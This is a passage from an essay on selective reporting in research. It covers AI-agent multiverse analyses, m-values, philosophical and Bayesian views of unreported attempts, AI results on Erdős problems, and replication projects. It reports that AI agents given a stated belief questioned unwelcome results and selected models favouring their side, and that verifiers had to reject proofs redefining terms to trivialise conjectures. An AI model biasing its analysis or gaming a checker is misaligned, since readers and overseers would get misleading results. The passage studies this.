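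Each agent worked through ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, looked at the results, and decided what to try next. After the tenth round it picked one of its 100 models to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

The two camps reported different results on all four questions. For immigration, they estimated the change in support for welfare associated with a one-percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. Their average estimates differed by 0.020, or 2 percentage points of support. Among 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey, those with opposing views on immigration differed by 0.028. Miao and colleagues also scrambled the immigration figures across countries and years, which removed any real connection with welfare attitudes. The camps still differed by 0.008, which must come from how the agents chose their analyses.

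In the logs, the camps' average results were nearly identical in the first round. The gap then grew with each round, and again when the agents picked which model to report. The agents had their beliefs from the start, so the beliefs seem to have made little difference until there were results to react to. This is close to the process Gelman and Loken had to infer from published papers, except that these agents ran the alternative analyses.

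Two agents looked at almost the same result, a simple model in which more immigration went with slightly less support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries explained it, and planned to adjust for them. That is a good reason to adjust, and across the whole experiment adjusting for country tended to make the results more negative, against the agent's side. The bias was in what prompted the adjustment, because the agent questioned the result and kept searching when the result went against its position, much as the memory team might check its computer logs only after a disappointing pilot.

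Miao and colleagues conclude that a stated belief is enough to produce this divergence, without any request for a particular answer. But their prompts went a little further. The pro-immigration persona was a scientist who approaches empirical analysis "from this perspective", and every round opened by telling the agent to recall its perspective. In nearly 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets, Bertran and colleagues found a weaker effect from belief alone. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible changed the conclusions only modestly, while telling the analyst to look for support had much more influence. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis rose by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, from the most sceptical prompt to the one that openly encouraged p-hacking. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gap in Miao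 and colleagues' study came from the belief and how much from the repeated reminders.

Reviewers would have rejected few of these reports. A second AI system, from a different company, checked for errors serious enough to make an estimate untrustworthy and passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). The results above come only from those 137. Reports from the two camps passed at similar rates. An AI agent had repaired statistical faults in the reports before this review, so 86% is not the pass rate for the agents' raw work. People with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model, with about as much detail as a published paper would give, but did not see the 99 models the agent had left out. The human reviewers often disagreed with one another, which suggests that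 people don't share a clear standard for what is defensible.

### Measuring how unusual an analysis is

A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and considers other data. Miao and colleagues propose an *m*-value, short for "multiverse value", which keeps the data fixed and asks how often another defensible analysis would give a result as extreme as the reported one. Let *A* be an analysis drawn at random from a reference set of defensible ones, *T*(*A*) its result, and *t*₀ the reported result. Then

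*m*(*t*₀) = 2 × min{ Pr[*T*(*A*) ≤ *t*₀], Pr[*T*(*A*) ≥ *t*₀] }

The formula doubles the share of analyses at or below the reported result or the share at or above it, whichever is smaller. The doubling follows the convention for two-sided p-values. In the memory team's table, one analysis in twelve gives 4 points or more, so *m* = 2 × 1/12, or 0.17.

To build a reference set for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues added 20 agents with no stated belief to the original 40. The 60 agents produced about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed the quality checks and the review. Among these, 71% of the estimates were negative and the rest positive. The most influential choice was how to measure immigration. Models based on the number of immigrants living in a country leaned strongly towards a negative effect, while models based on the flow of migration leaned towards a positive one. The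 pro-immigration agents used flow more often than the anti-immigration agents.

Miao and colleagues then calculated *m*-values for 897 analyses from the 42 human teams, using each analysis's Z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error). If those analyses were random draws from the reference set, 5% of them, or about 45, would have *m* below 0.05, but 13.5%, or about 121, did. The share with *m* below 0.01 was 1.8%, compared with an expected 1%. About 40% of the human teams' statistically significant analyses had *m* below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. Miao and colleagues call this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting.

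### Whether a wide spread shows bias

The human analyses seem to come from the edges of the reference set more often than expected by chance. But careful researchers choose the method they think is best, not one at random, and if few others use it, an honest result may have a small *m*-value. The 897 analyses also came from only 42 teams, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for much of the excess. The teams reported an average of 21 analyses each, and a team that reports that many isn't showing only its favourite.

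The human and AI analyses also went through different checks. Miao and colleagues put the agents' models through repair and review, but required only that the human models have a usable Z-statistic and come from researchers who had stated a position on immigration. A common mistake is to treat people from the same country as independent when they share the same immigration figures. This makes the standard error too small and the Z-statistic too large, so an analysis can land in the tail even if nobody selected it for its result.

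Gao and Xiao (2026) show how much such faults can matter in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, which used AI agents to reassess ten published papers in business and economics. One agent listed the possible choices, and a second rated each option as valid or invalid before any estimates were calculated. In three of the papers, the second agent rated the authors' main choice as invalid. In one of these, 95% of the valid analyses agreed with the published direction of the effect, but only 3% also reached significance, largely because the authors had treated related observations as independent. The validity ratings came from an AI system and could be wrong. Even so, a multiverse that weights all analyses equally would give the paper's flawed method as much weight as the correct one.

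Some analysts also disagree because they are answering different questions. "Do referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players?" could be about the simple difference in rates, or about whether referees treat otherwise similar players differently, which requires adjusting for a player's position. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao asked 150 agents how trading in a large investment fund had changed over ten years. For trading volume, the middle half of the answers covered a range of 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of that range came from whether an agent counted shares or dollars. Among agents that made the same choice, that range was at most 0.25 points. The agents hardly disagreed about the facts, since the number of shares traded and their value in dollars can change at different rates.

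Fixing the question does not remove all of the spread in estimates. Bertran and colleagues told every analyst exactly which quantity to estimate, but the estimates for a question about television news and political views still ranged from negative to positive. Miao and colleagues found a similar gap between the camps when they specified the quantity in advance. Different questions explain part of the disagreement, sometimes most of it, but beliefs can still affect the answer when the question is precise.

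Another weakness of the *m*-value is that it depends on how many versions of each analysis the reference set contains. Suppose the memory team could score its digit test in ten slightly different ways. The digit analyses would grow from 4 to 40 and the whole set from 12 to 48. If none of the new results reached 4 points, the *m*-value of the published gain would fall from 0.17 to 0.04, even though the new analyses would add no evidence about word recall. The agents in the immigration study had instructions to vary the countries, the years and the kinds of people they included. Analyses of small subsamples tend to have small Z-statistics, so an ordinary full-sample result looks extreme in a set with many of them.

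Miao and colleagues say that an *m*-value has meaning only relative to a declared reference set. They rebuilt the set with another company's AI system. Of the human analyses that the first set had placed inside or outside the extreme 5%, the new set placed 93% the same way. This shows that the choice of AI system matters little, but it doesn't show that a different set of instructions would give the same answer.

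Agreement among analysts can also mislead. When Gao and Xiao showed their AI agents the five top-rated reports, the spread of estimates narrowed sharply, mostly because the agents copied what they saw. Earlier written reviews from other agents, which might have corrected real mistakes, had barely changed the spread.

An *m*-value of 0.03 is therefore a good reason to look closely at an analysis, but it can't show whether someone picked the result for its size, used an unusual method, made an honest error or asked a different question. In Miao and colleagues' study, the better evidence of bias comes from the agents' logs, which show that the agents made choices in response to the results, and from the scrambled data, which contained no true effect for either camp to find. There is no comparable record of what the human teams tried before they reported.

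## Whether unreported attempts weaken the evidence for a result

Suppose two laboratories publish identical papers. Each tested the memory exercise on retired adults, ran the one analysis it had fixed in advance, and found a gain of 4 points in word recall with p = 0.03. Lab A had never run such a study before. Lab B had run twenty and published only the one with the highest gain. Every sentence in both papers is true, and nobody adjusted the published analysis after seeing the data. Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether a reader who learns of the nineteen unpublished studies should believe Lab B's result less, partly because the example doesn't say what those studies tested.

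### The case against Lab B, and the reply

The argument for believing Lab B less has three premises.

1. A result is good evidence for a claim only if it would probably not have appeared had the claim been false.
2. If nothing the labs tested has any effect, Lab A had a 3% chance of a result with p ≤ 0.03, and Lab B had a 46% chance of at least one.
3. Lab B would have published whichever study came out best, so a reader of its paper learns only that the best of twenty studies came out this well.

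If all three are right, Lab B's paper is much weaker evidence than Lab A's.

Those who disagree often start from a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The context of discovery covers how somebody came upon a claim, which is a subject for psychologists and historians. The context of justification covers whether the claim is well supported, which depends only on how the claim relates to the evidence. By this reasoning, unreported attempts do not weaken the evidence from Lab B's published study, because they do not change its participants' scores.

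Reichenbach's distinction is a reason to ignore what inspired the researchers, because a hunch isn't evidence about memory. But the nineteen completed experiments are evidence, so the distinction doesn't justify ignoring their data.

The likelihood principle makes the reply more precise. The likelihood of an effect is the probability of the observed data if that effect were the true one. Under the principle, two datasets carry the same evidence about an effect if their likelihoods are proportional, whatever else the researchers might have observed or done. Suppose a researcher matches participants in pairs, has one of each pair do the exercise, and finds that the exerciser scored higher in 9 of 12 pairs. Let θ be the chance that the exerciser wins. If the plan was to test 12 pairs, the likelihood is 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³. If the plan was to continue until the third loss, which came in the twelfth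 pair, it is 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³. The p-values are 0.073 and 0.033 (counting only results that favour the exercise). They differ because a p-value depends partly on results that could have occurred but didn't, and the two plans allow different ones. The likelihoods differ only by a constant factor, so the evidence is the same under the principle. Its supporters find it absurd that a private intention about when to stop could change the evidence from twelve pairs of scores.

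This attacks the first premise, which relies on results that might have appeared. But the principle protects Lab B less than it seems to, because it applies to everything a person has observed, and the reader has observed only the highest of twenty results. Suppose all twenty studies tested the same exercise, with a true effect of θ standard errors. With φ and Φ describing the bell curve as before, the likelihood of a single result *z* is φ(*z* − θ), and that of a highest result *z* is

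20 φ(*z* − θ) Φ(*z* − θ)¹⁹

because the other nineteen must all fall below *z*. The extra factor depends on θ, so the two likelihoods are not proportional. With *z* = 2.17, the first is greatest if the true gain is 4 points, and the second if it is about 0.8 points. Anyone who accepts the likelihood principle and knows how Lab B chose its study should therefore read the two papers differently.

### Severe tests and theories fitted to known facts

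The philosopher Deborah Mayo rejects the likelihood principle and defends the first premise. In Mayo's account, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. She counts the whole procedure as the test, including any search that preceded the published analysis. A useless exercise would rarely pass Lab A's procedure but would pass Lab B's almost half the time, so the same scores come from a severe test in Lab A but not in Lab B.

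Mayo holds that some searches do not weaken the evidence for a result. In 2006 Mayo and the statistician David Cox compared hunting for a significant result with searching a DNA database for the source of a crime scene sample. The chance of a match with any given innocent person is tiny, and each failure to match almost rules out one person as the source. A match after thousands of failures is therefore stronger evidence than a match with the first person checked. So a reader has to consider how easily the search could have produced a false success, as well as how many attempts failed.

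Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a theory gains more support from a fact it predicted than from one it was built to fit. They call the second case accommodation. Lab B's paper resembles accommodation, since the lab chose its claim to suit a result it already had. Most who favour prediction think its advantage is indirect.

Hitchcock and Sober argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that the danger is overfitting, in which a theory fits the random error in the known data. A curve with enough adjustable parameters will pass through twenty points exactly but may miss the twenty-first badly. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when the theorist's methods don't guard against overfitting. One safeguard is to penalize a theory for each adjustable parameter. On this view, a successful prediction is useful to outsiders, who often can't check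 for overfitting directly, as a sign that the theorist avoided it. If Lab B had disclosed its twenty studies and applied the Bonferroni correction, it would have taken a precaution of this kind, and its result would not have survived the correction.

Peter Lipton emphasized fudging. A theorist who already knows the answer has a motive to adjust the theory or its background assumptions to produce it, and readers may not notice that the fit is forced. Someone making a prediction doesn't know which adjustments would help. Roger White, in a 2003 paper, asked instead what explains the fit between theory and fact. If the theorist designed the theory to fit the facts, the design explains it. If those facts played no part in the design, one good explanation is that the theorist has a reliable way of finding true theories, which is a reason to trust this one. The same reasoning applies to the labs.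 Lab B's twenty tries largely explain its success, whereas Lab A either was lucky, at odds of about 1 in 30, or had a good idea.

In all three accounts, the history of a theory is evidence about something readers cannot easily inspect, such as its hidden flexibility or its author's judgement. This makes the accounts easier to reconcile with sceptical views. *On the Predilections for Predictions* (Harker, 2008), for example, argued that the advantage of prediction has an extremely limited role in confirming theories. Harker may be right when readers can fully inspect a theory and all the relevant data, but readers of Lab B's paper cannot do this because 95% of the data are unpublished.

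### One exercise tested twenty times, or twenty exercises

The epidemiologist John Ioannidis provided a way to quantify the dispute in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). Suppose 10% of the exercises that researchers test work, each study has 80% power, and the significance threshold is 5%. Out of 1,000 exercises, 100 work, and 80 of those give a significant result. Of the 900 that don't work, 45 give a significant result by chance. Of the 125 significant results, 80 are true, so a reader should give Lab A's result a 64% chance of being true.

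Now suppose that Lab B tested one exercise twenty times, in independent studies, and that the reader knows only that at least one study was significant. If the exercise works, this was almost certain to happen. If it doesn't, the chance is the familiar 64% for twenty independent tests, which matches Lab A's 64% only by coincidence. Out of 1,000 such searches, about 100 successes are real and 577 are false, and the reader's belief should fall to 15%. For a prior probability π, power 1 − β, threshold α and *n* tests, the general formula is

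π(1 − βⁿ) / [π(1 − βⁿ) + (1 − π)(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)]

With five tests, the probability is 33%. As *n* grows, it falls towards the reader's initial 10%, because a lab that never stops testing will eventually get a significant result whether or not the exercise works.

Ioannidis designed this formula for several teams working on the same question. If twenty labs each test the exercise once and only a successful one publishes, the arithmetic is the same as for Lab B, even though each lab behaved like Lab A. Lab A may be one of the twenty, so its honesty about its own history can't guarantee the 64%. That figure depends on how results were selected from the full set of studies before they reached the reader, no matter who selected them.

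The 15% also depends on the reader not knowing how the other nineteen studies turned out. If the reader learned that all of them had failed, the chance that the exercise works would drop below one in a trillion, because nineteen studies would almost never all miss a real effect that each had an 80% chance of detecting. That figure is only illustrative, since actual studies share faults and often have much less power, but the unreported studies would still be far stronger evidence than the published one.

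Suppose instead that Lab B tested twenty different exercises, each with its own 10% chance of working. On average it would get 1.6 true positives and 0.9 false ones, again a ratio of 64 to 36. Testing more exercises increases true and false positives in the same proportion, so if Lab B published one of its significant results, a reader should believe it exactly as much as Lab A's.

The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to a general form of this result in 1994. In classical statistics, researchers who choose what to infer after looking at the data must correct for that choice. They don't need to in Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior probability using the data. A Bayesian with the full data has already taken all twenty results into account, including which one is highest, so being told which is highest adds no information.

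Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, explains why a Bayesian can reasonably ignore how a result was selected. Suppose a researcher measures ten treatments twenty times each and picks the one with the highest average. A full prior distribution for treatment effects contains as much information as exact measurements of thousands of other treatments, so the noisy averages of the other nine add practically nothing. But suppose the researcher took 200 measurements of one treatment, split them at random into ten groups, and reported the highest group average. A Bayesian who saw only that average would have to allow for the selection, because all ten averages estimate the same quantity.

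The statistician Daniel Yekutieli made a similar distinction in 2012, which García Rasines describes in *Selective Inference* as two ways of generating a publishable result. In the first, the effect stays fixed and the researcher draws new data until some of them qualify. In the second, the researcher draws a new effect along with each new dataset. With Ioannidis's numbers and no limit on attempts, a reader who knows only that the result was significant should put the probability that the effect is real at 10% in the first case and 64% in the second. Knowing which of these Lab B was doing resolves most of the puzzle about the two labs.

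The remaining question is whether a reader can have a prior as firm as "each exercise has a 10% chance, regardless of the others". *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) reports that earlier investigators agreed that selection seems to make no difference only because the prior treats the effects as independent. Senn (2008) instead proposed a hierarchical model in which the effects share a common source that is uncertain.

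Suppose a reader thinks memory exercises are equally likely to be a promising field, where 20% of them work, or a hopeless one, where none do. Each exercise still has a 10% chance of working before it is tested, and the one behind Lab A's single significant result still has a 64% chance. But in a promising field, Lab B would have gotten about four significant results out of twenty. If it got exactly one, the field is probably hopeless, and the chance that the published exercise works is only 11%. The nineteen failures tested other exercises, but they lower this chance because they are evidence about how often memory exercises work.

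Dawid largely accepts the warning. In a comment on Senn's post, he wrote that choosing what to infer after seeing the data can enormously increase the influence of the prior, so that a conventional prior may produce "formal posterior inferences you simply should not believe". Mayo, who hosted the post, asked what it means to call a prior wrong, and got no agreed answer. This is a weakness in the Bayesian position, because the whole correction depends on a prior that nobody can check against the paper.

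Dawid's argument also requires the full data. A reader who has only the published study needs a different calculation, and Harville's *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection* (2022) considers one that uses the probability of the data given that they passed the selection. Mayo and the Bayesians still disagree about why Lab B's unreported studies matter, but in practice both would want to know what those studies were. Only a reader who knows that they tested unrelated claims, and who has good independent grounds for the prior, can safely ignore them.

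### A proof, a battery and a trawl

Suppose a computer program fails to prove a theorem 5,000 times and then succeeds with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The failures are no reason to doubt the theorem. In Ioannidis's formula, α is the chance that a false claim passes the test, which is practically zero here. If α is zero, a claim that passes has a 100% chance of being true, whatever the prior and however many attempts there were. As djbinder (2026) puts it in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a theorem stays proved once somebody has proved it. A reader only needs to check that the theorem as written in Lean is the one mathematicians had in mind.

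Unreported attempts also do little to weaken the evidence from a working device. If a team builds 3,000 batteries to different recipes and one of them powers a lamp for a year, the lamp is good evidence that the battery works, because a bad battery couldn't keep it lit that long by luck. But if the team reports only that this battery had the highest capacity in a single noisy measurement, the reported capacity is probably too high, for the same reason as the best of the memory team's twelve analyses. One lit lamp also doesn't show whether the recipe works every time or once in fifty, which matters to a customer who orders another battery made to it.

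A researcher might check word recall against 1,000 questionnaire answers and find that people who dislike marzipan remember more words, with p = 0.03. About 50 of the answers would reach significance by chance. If one in 1,000 has a real connection with memory, Ioannidis's calculation gives this finding less than a 2% chance of being true. A reader who finds the marzipan theory silly will be sceptical without hearing about the other 999 answers. The greater risk is that the search finds something plausible, such as a link with hours of sleep, and the researcher presents it as a prediction. A reader who initially gave that link a 10% chance of being real might then raise the estimate to 64%.

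Failures matter more for some of these results than for others because the final checks differ. A proof that passes Lean's check is correct, but a correlation that passes a test at the 5% level may well be noise, and each further attempt gives noise another chance to pass. Many results fall in between. Suppose a program writes a proof in ordinary prose for each of 4,000 problems, gets 200 right, and sends them all to a referee who approves every correct proof and misses the error in 2% of the wrong ones. The referee approves 200 correct proofs and 76 faulty ones, so an approved proof has a 72% chance of being correct. If the program had got only 40 right, the chance would be 34%, even with the same referee and equally convincing proofs. A reader of such a proof therefore needs to know the program's success rate, which is the prior probability that the proof is correct.

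When a program proves a theorem in Lean, its success rate has no bearing on whether the theorem is true. But that rate is still the best guide to whether the program will solve the next problem. Someone who sees only the successes can be right to believe every one of them and still badly overestimate how often the program succeeds.

### Success rates on open mathematical problems

The mathematician Terence Tao calls the bias against disclosing negative results one of the biggest obstacles to judging how often AI tools succeed. People and companies have little incentive to announce that their tool made no progress on an open problem, and such announcements are less likely to spread. In April 2026 Tao described the record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

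Much of the counting has used problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, hundreds of which are listed on a public website. Early in the year, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported on a database of AI attempts at these problems, with success rates of 1% to 2%. In May, Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tried all 353 open Erdős statements they had in Lean and resolved nine, or 2.5%. They also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences, or 9%.

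A count of successes can mislead even when the number of attempts is reported. The nine statements came from only seven problems, because some problems have several parts or versions. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counts only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Another project screened 700 Erdős problems and reported 13 successes, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a rate of proof. Some of the successes were existing solutions that the AI had found in the literature, and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

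Companies were slower to report how many problems they had attempted. On 1 August OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the company had not revealed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. In October OpenAI released a much larger collection of results and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was also publishing statistics on the problems attempted. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and had results on 372 of them, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

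The 372 results came from 4,000 attempts, a rate of 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as settling special cases, so the rate for full solutions is about 6%. Only 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean. For the others, readers depend on a fallible check, like a referee's, so the number of attempts affects how much to trust them. Within days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Outsiders can now count most of the failures but can't see what went wrong in them, because the company published summaries of the model's reasoning only for ten results.

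A higher success rate may only mean that the problems were easier. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that in June the best AI system solved six or seven of the ten research problems in a test called First Proof. Mathematicians had already solved all ten and kept the answers private, so every problem was known to have a fairly short proof. Adamczewski and Bloom instead tested five AI models on open problems. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, picked 68 conjectures that seemed the hardest and most interesting, and each model got one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. They fixed the list in advance and reported every outcome, partly in answer to a lecture in which Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none.

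Each resolution had to pass a program that replays the proof in Lean and confirms that it proves the original statement. Adamczewski and Bloom took unusual care over this program, which, for example, rejects any proof that redefines a term to make the conjecture trivial. Such precautions matter more as the number of attempts grows. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly passing, a success on a single attempt would be beyond reasonable doubt, but 4,000 attempts would have a 0.4% chance of producing at least one false success.

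They then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more conjectures. One of the five it resolved in total was Erdős's first problem in the list, from 1931, which it disproved. The repeated attempts show differences in success rate that five separate papers would not. The model resolved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but it resolved two others only once in three attempts each. It also made 172 complete attempts on 56 of the other conjectures and resolved none of them.

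The same gap appears in the costs. The two successes in the main test cost $218 and $247, and a paper about either one could accurately report that figure. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a resolution, including failures, at roughly $10,000. They spent over $220,000 on all their attempts and got five resolutions, or about $44,000 each. The failures don't make any of the five proofs less secure, but a mathematician budgeting for work on another unsolved conjecture should take them into account.

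## Replication and advance commitment as checks on selection

A reader who can't see the unreported branches can still ask for a test that those branches couldn't have influenced. Someone can repeat the study on new data after publication, or the researchers can commit to a plan before they see any results. Some other common checks don't correct for the luck in a selected result.

### Rerunning, reanalysing and repeating a study

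Another researcher could check the memory team's 4-point gain in three ways. Rerunning the team's analysis on the same data tests whether the result is reproducible. Analysing those data in other defensible ways tests whether it is robust. Collecting new data to answer the same question is a replication. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* uses the terms this way, but many researchers don't. For example, the best-known replication project in psychology has "reproducibility" in its title.

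The three checks differ in what they do to the random error in an estimate. Suppose the exercise truly adds 1 point, so that luck supplied the other 3, and that the team ran a single analysis and published it because it was significant. Rerunning the analysis gives 4 points again, since the same people with the same good memories are still in the exercise group. A second analysis whose error has a correlation of 0.8 with the first keeps 80% of the luck on average, and so gives about 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 points. New participants bring new luck, which averages zero, so the average replication gives 1 point. (If the team had instead picked the highest of several analyses, the others would tend to come out below 3.4, because they are the ones that lost.)

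Reproduction is still worth attempting because it catches other faults. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers published from 2009 to 2018 and found them available for only 24%. Of the 143 papers they tested, 54% reproduced exactly and 74% at least approximately, which meant within 15% of the original effect or 0.05 of the original p-value. They got at least approximate agreement for about 88% of papers when they had both the data and the computer code, but for only about 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources. Coding mistakes, poor records and incomplete descriptions can all cause such failures, but a lucky result passes easily if its records are good.

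Varying the analysis is a harder test, but effect sizes often barely change. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. In the alternative analyses, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of its published size. Aczel and colleagues gave the data to independent analysts and found a larger drop, though still smaller than researchers usually find with new data.

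### What happened on new data

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 psychology studies for *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*. They drew on the 2008 issues of three prominent journals and usually repeated the last experiment in a paper. Each team used the original materials where it could get them, asked the original authors to comment on its plan, and registered the plan publicly. The group then reported every result. The original researchers had claimed a positive finding in 97 of the 100 studies. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as published, about 89 replications should have been significant, but only 35 were.

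Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026) reported a larger project in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026 in the same issue as the study by Aczel and colleagues. They tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original researchers had not analysed. Both projects converted effects to correlations where possible, so that 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

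| | Open Science Collaboration | Tyner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers | 2008, three journals | 2009–2018, 54 journals |
| Significant again, in the original direction | 36% of studies | 49% of papers, 55% of claims |
| Typical sample, original and replication | about 54 and 68 | 206 and 545 |
| Typical effect, original and replication | 0.40 and 0.20 (means) | 0.25 and 0.10 (medians) |
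| Replication effect smaller than the original | 83% of studies | 80% of papers |

The success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling each replication with the original study, but this counts the luck in the original result as evidence again. Neither project randomly sampled its field, because teams took on studies they had the resources to repeat.

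Even so, effects shrank much more in replications than in reanalyses of the old data. In economics and political science, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues found that effects kept 99% of their size on reanalysis. When Tyner and colleagues replicated papers in these fields, the median effect fell from 0.28 to 0.13 in economics and from 0.16 to 0.05 in political science. They replicated only 24 economics papers and 15 political science papers, and the two projects examined different sets of papers. But one would expect this pattern if selecting lucky results had inflated the published effects.

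### How much of the fall selection can explain

The filter at the significance threshold would cause some fall even if every researcher ran one honest analysis. We can estimate how much by treating the average replication result as the true effect. In the psychology project, that is a correlation of 0.20, or about 1.5 standard errors in a study with 54 participants. The winner's curse formula for results that pass the threshold then predicts that significant studies of this size would report 0.34 on average. The original studies reported 0.40, so the filter would account for about two-thirds of the fall. With Tyner and colleagues' figures, the calculation predicts 0.18, compared with the published 0.25, so the filter would account for about half of the fall. These estimates are rough because the calculation assumes that every study has the same true effect and the typical sample size.

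Replication Index's *replication failures* reaches a similar conclusion by applying a statistical model called z-curve to 222 significant original results from two replication projects. The model, which accounts for the filter at the significance threshold, predicted that 68% of the results would be significant again in exact repeats of the studies, but only 43% were in the projects' actual replications.

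Selection among analyses may explain some of the remainder. A team that reports the best of several analyses can clear the threshold by a wide margin through luck, and a model based on published p-values may treat that lucky result as evidence of a strong effect. The two projects also provide some evidence on each of several other possible explanations.

Low power in the original studies is part of the selection explanation, because the filter exaggerates effects more when power is low. Low power in the replications, however, is a rival explanation for their failures. Tyner and colleagues report a median power of 99.6%, but that is the chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 people would reach significance only about 65% of the time. In the psychology project, a true correlation of 0.20 and a sample of 68 would give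 38% power, close to the 36% of replications that succeeded. A failed replication is therefore weak evidence that an effect is exactly zero.

However, low power makes estimates noisier without making them smaller on average, provided that researchers report all of them, so it can't explain why the effects halved. The Open Science Collaboration also found that the p-values of its 64 failed replications were spread widely, only slightly differently from how they would be if all 64 effects were zero. If most of those effects had been real but small, more of the p-values should have fallen just above 0.05.

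Changes in the population or the setting are harder to rule out. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on why Obama mattered to the original claim. Haphazard differences of this kind should strengthen effects about as often as they weaken them, yet about four in five replications gave a smaller effect. Defenders of the original studies could answer that researchers adjust their materials until they suit the local participants, so a change of setting usually weakens the effect.

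One result in the 2026 project does suggest that settings or methods mattered. In 16 of the 164 papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction, while chance would produce about four such reversals if none of the effects existed. Selecting lucky results explains why effects shrink towards their true size on replication, but not why a real effect would reverse.

Some replications may have been done badly. The Open Science Collaboration checked whether success correlated with the replicating team's expertise or with the team's rating of its own work. Both correlations were close to zero (−0.10 and −0.07), although a team that misunderstood a procedure might still have rated its work highly. The strength of the original evidence predicted success much better. When the original p-value was below 0.001, 63% of replications succeeded, but when it was above 0.04, only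 two of eleven did. Selection would produce this pattern, because results that barely passed the threshold are the most likely to have depended on luck.

Finally, few of the hypotheses that researchers test may be true. If 10% are true and studies have 50% power, as in Smaldino's *Five Models of Science, Illustrating How Selection Shapes Methods*, then only about half of positive results are true by Ioannidis's calculation. If researchers repeated all the positive studies with 90% power, about half would succeed, much as in the 2026 project. In the psychology project, surprising findings also replicated less often, as one would expect if they were less likely to be true from the start. A shortage of true hypotheses determines how much damage selection does, but it cannot make the average effect fall without selection. If researchers published every result, a second round of studies would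 give the same average effect as the first.

Selection is the best-supported explanation for most of the fall, then, though the reversed results suggest that it isn't the only one.

### Commitments before the result is known

Replication detects a selected result only after publication. Researchers can prevent the selection by committing to their choices before the result can influence them.

To preregister a study, researchers deposit a dated plan in a public registry, normally before they collect the data. The memory team might commit to testing word recall in retired adults, excluding inattentive participants. If it follows that plan, it would have run the same analysis on any data that chance produced, so a p-value of 0.03 has its usual meaning. But the team can still choose not to publish, and researchers had not shared 38% of the registered studies described earlier. A laboratory could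 also preregister twenty studies and publish only the best one. A loose plan also restricts the team very little, since the team can decide later who counts as "inattentive".

In a registered report, the journal also commits in advance. According to *Practical routes to preregistration* (2025), *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it. Reviewers judge the question and the plan before the researchers collect any data. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the plan. After that, the researchers can make only minor changes to the plan, with the editor's permission. Because the editor can't reject the paper for a null result, the researchers don't need a significant one to get published.

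The format doesn't cover what happened before submission. If the memory team piloted ten exercises and submitted a plan for the most promising one, the new data would give a fair estimate for that exercise, but readers might learn nothing about the other nine. The team could also withdraw its paper after a disappointing result, although it would give up a guaranteed publication.

Researchers who already have their data can get some of the same protection by setting part of it aside. The memory team, for example, could split its retired adults at random into two halves, try whatever analyses it likes on the first half, settle on one, and run it once on the second. Because the second half contains different people, the luck that made the analysis look good in the first doesn't carry over. Using half the participants makes the estimate less precise. The standard error rises from 1.8 points to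 about 2.6, and no gain below 5.1 points could reach significance. If the team dislikes the answer, goes back to the first half and then tries the second half again, it loses some of the protection because it has started selecting on both. Holding out data also doesn't reveal a fault that affects the whole study, such as a badly designed memory test, and the team can still decline to publish.

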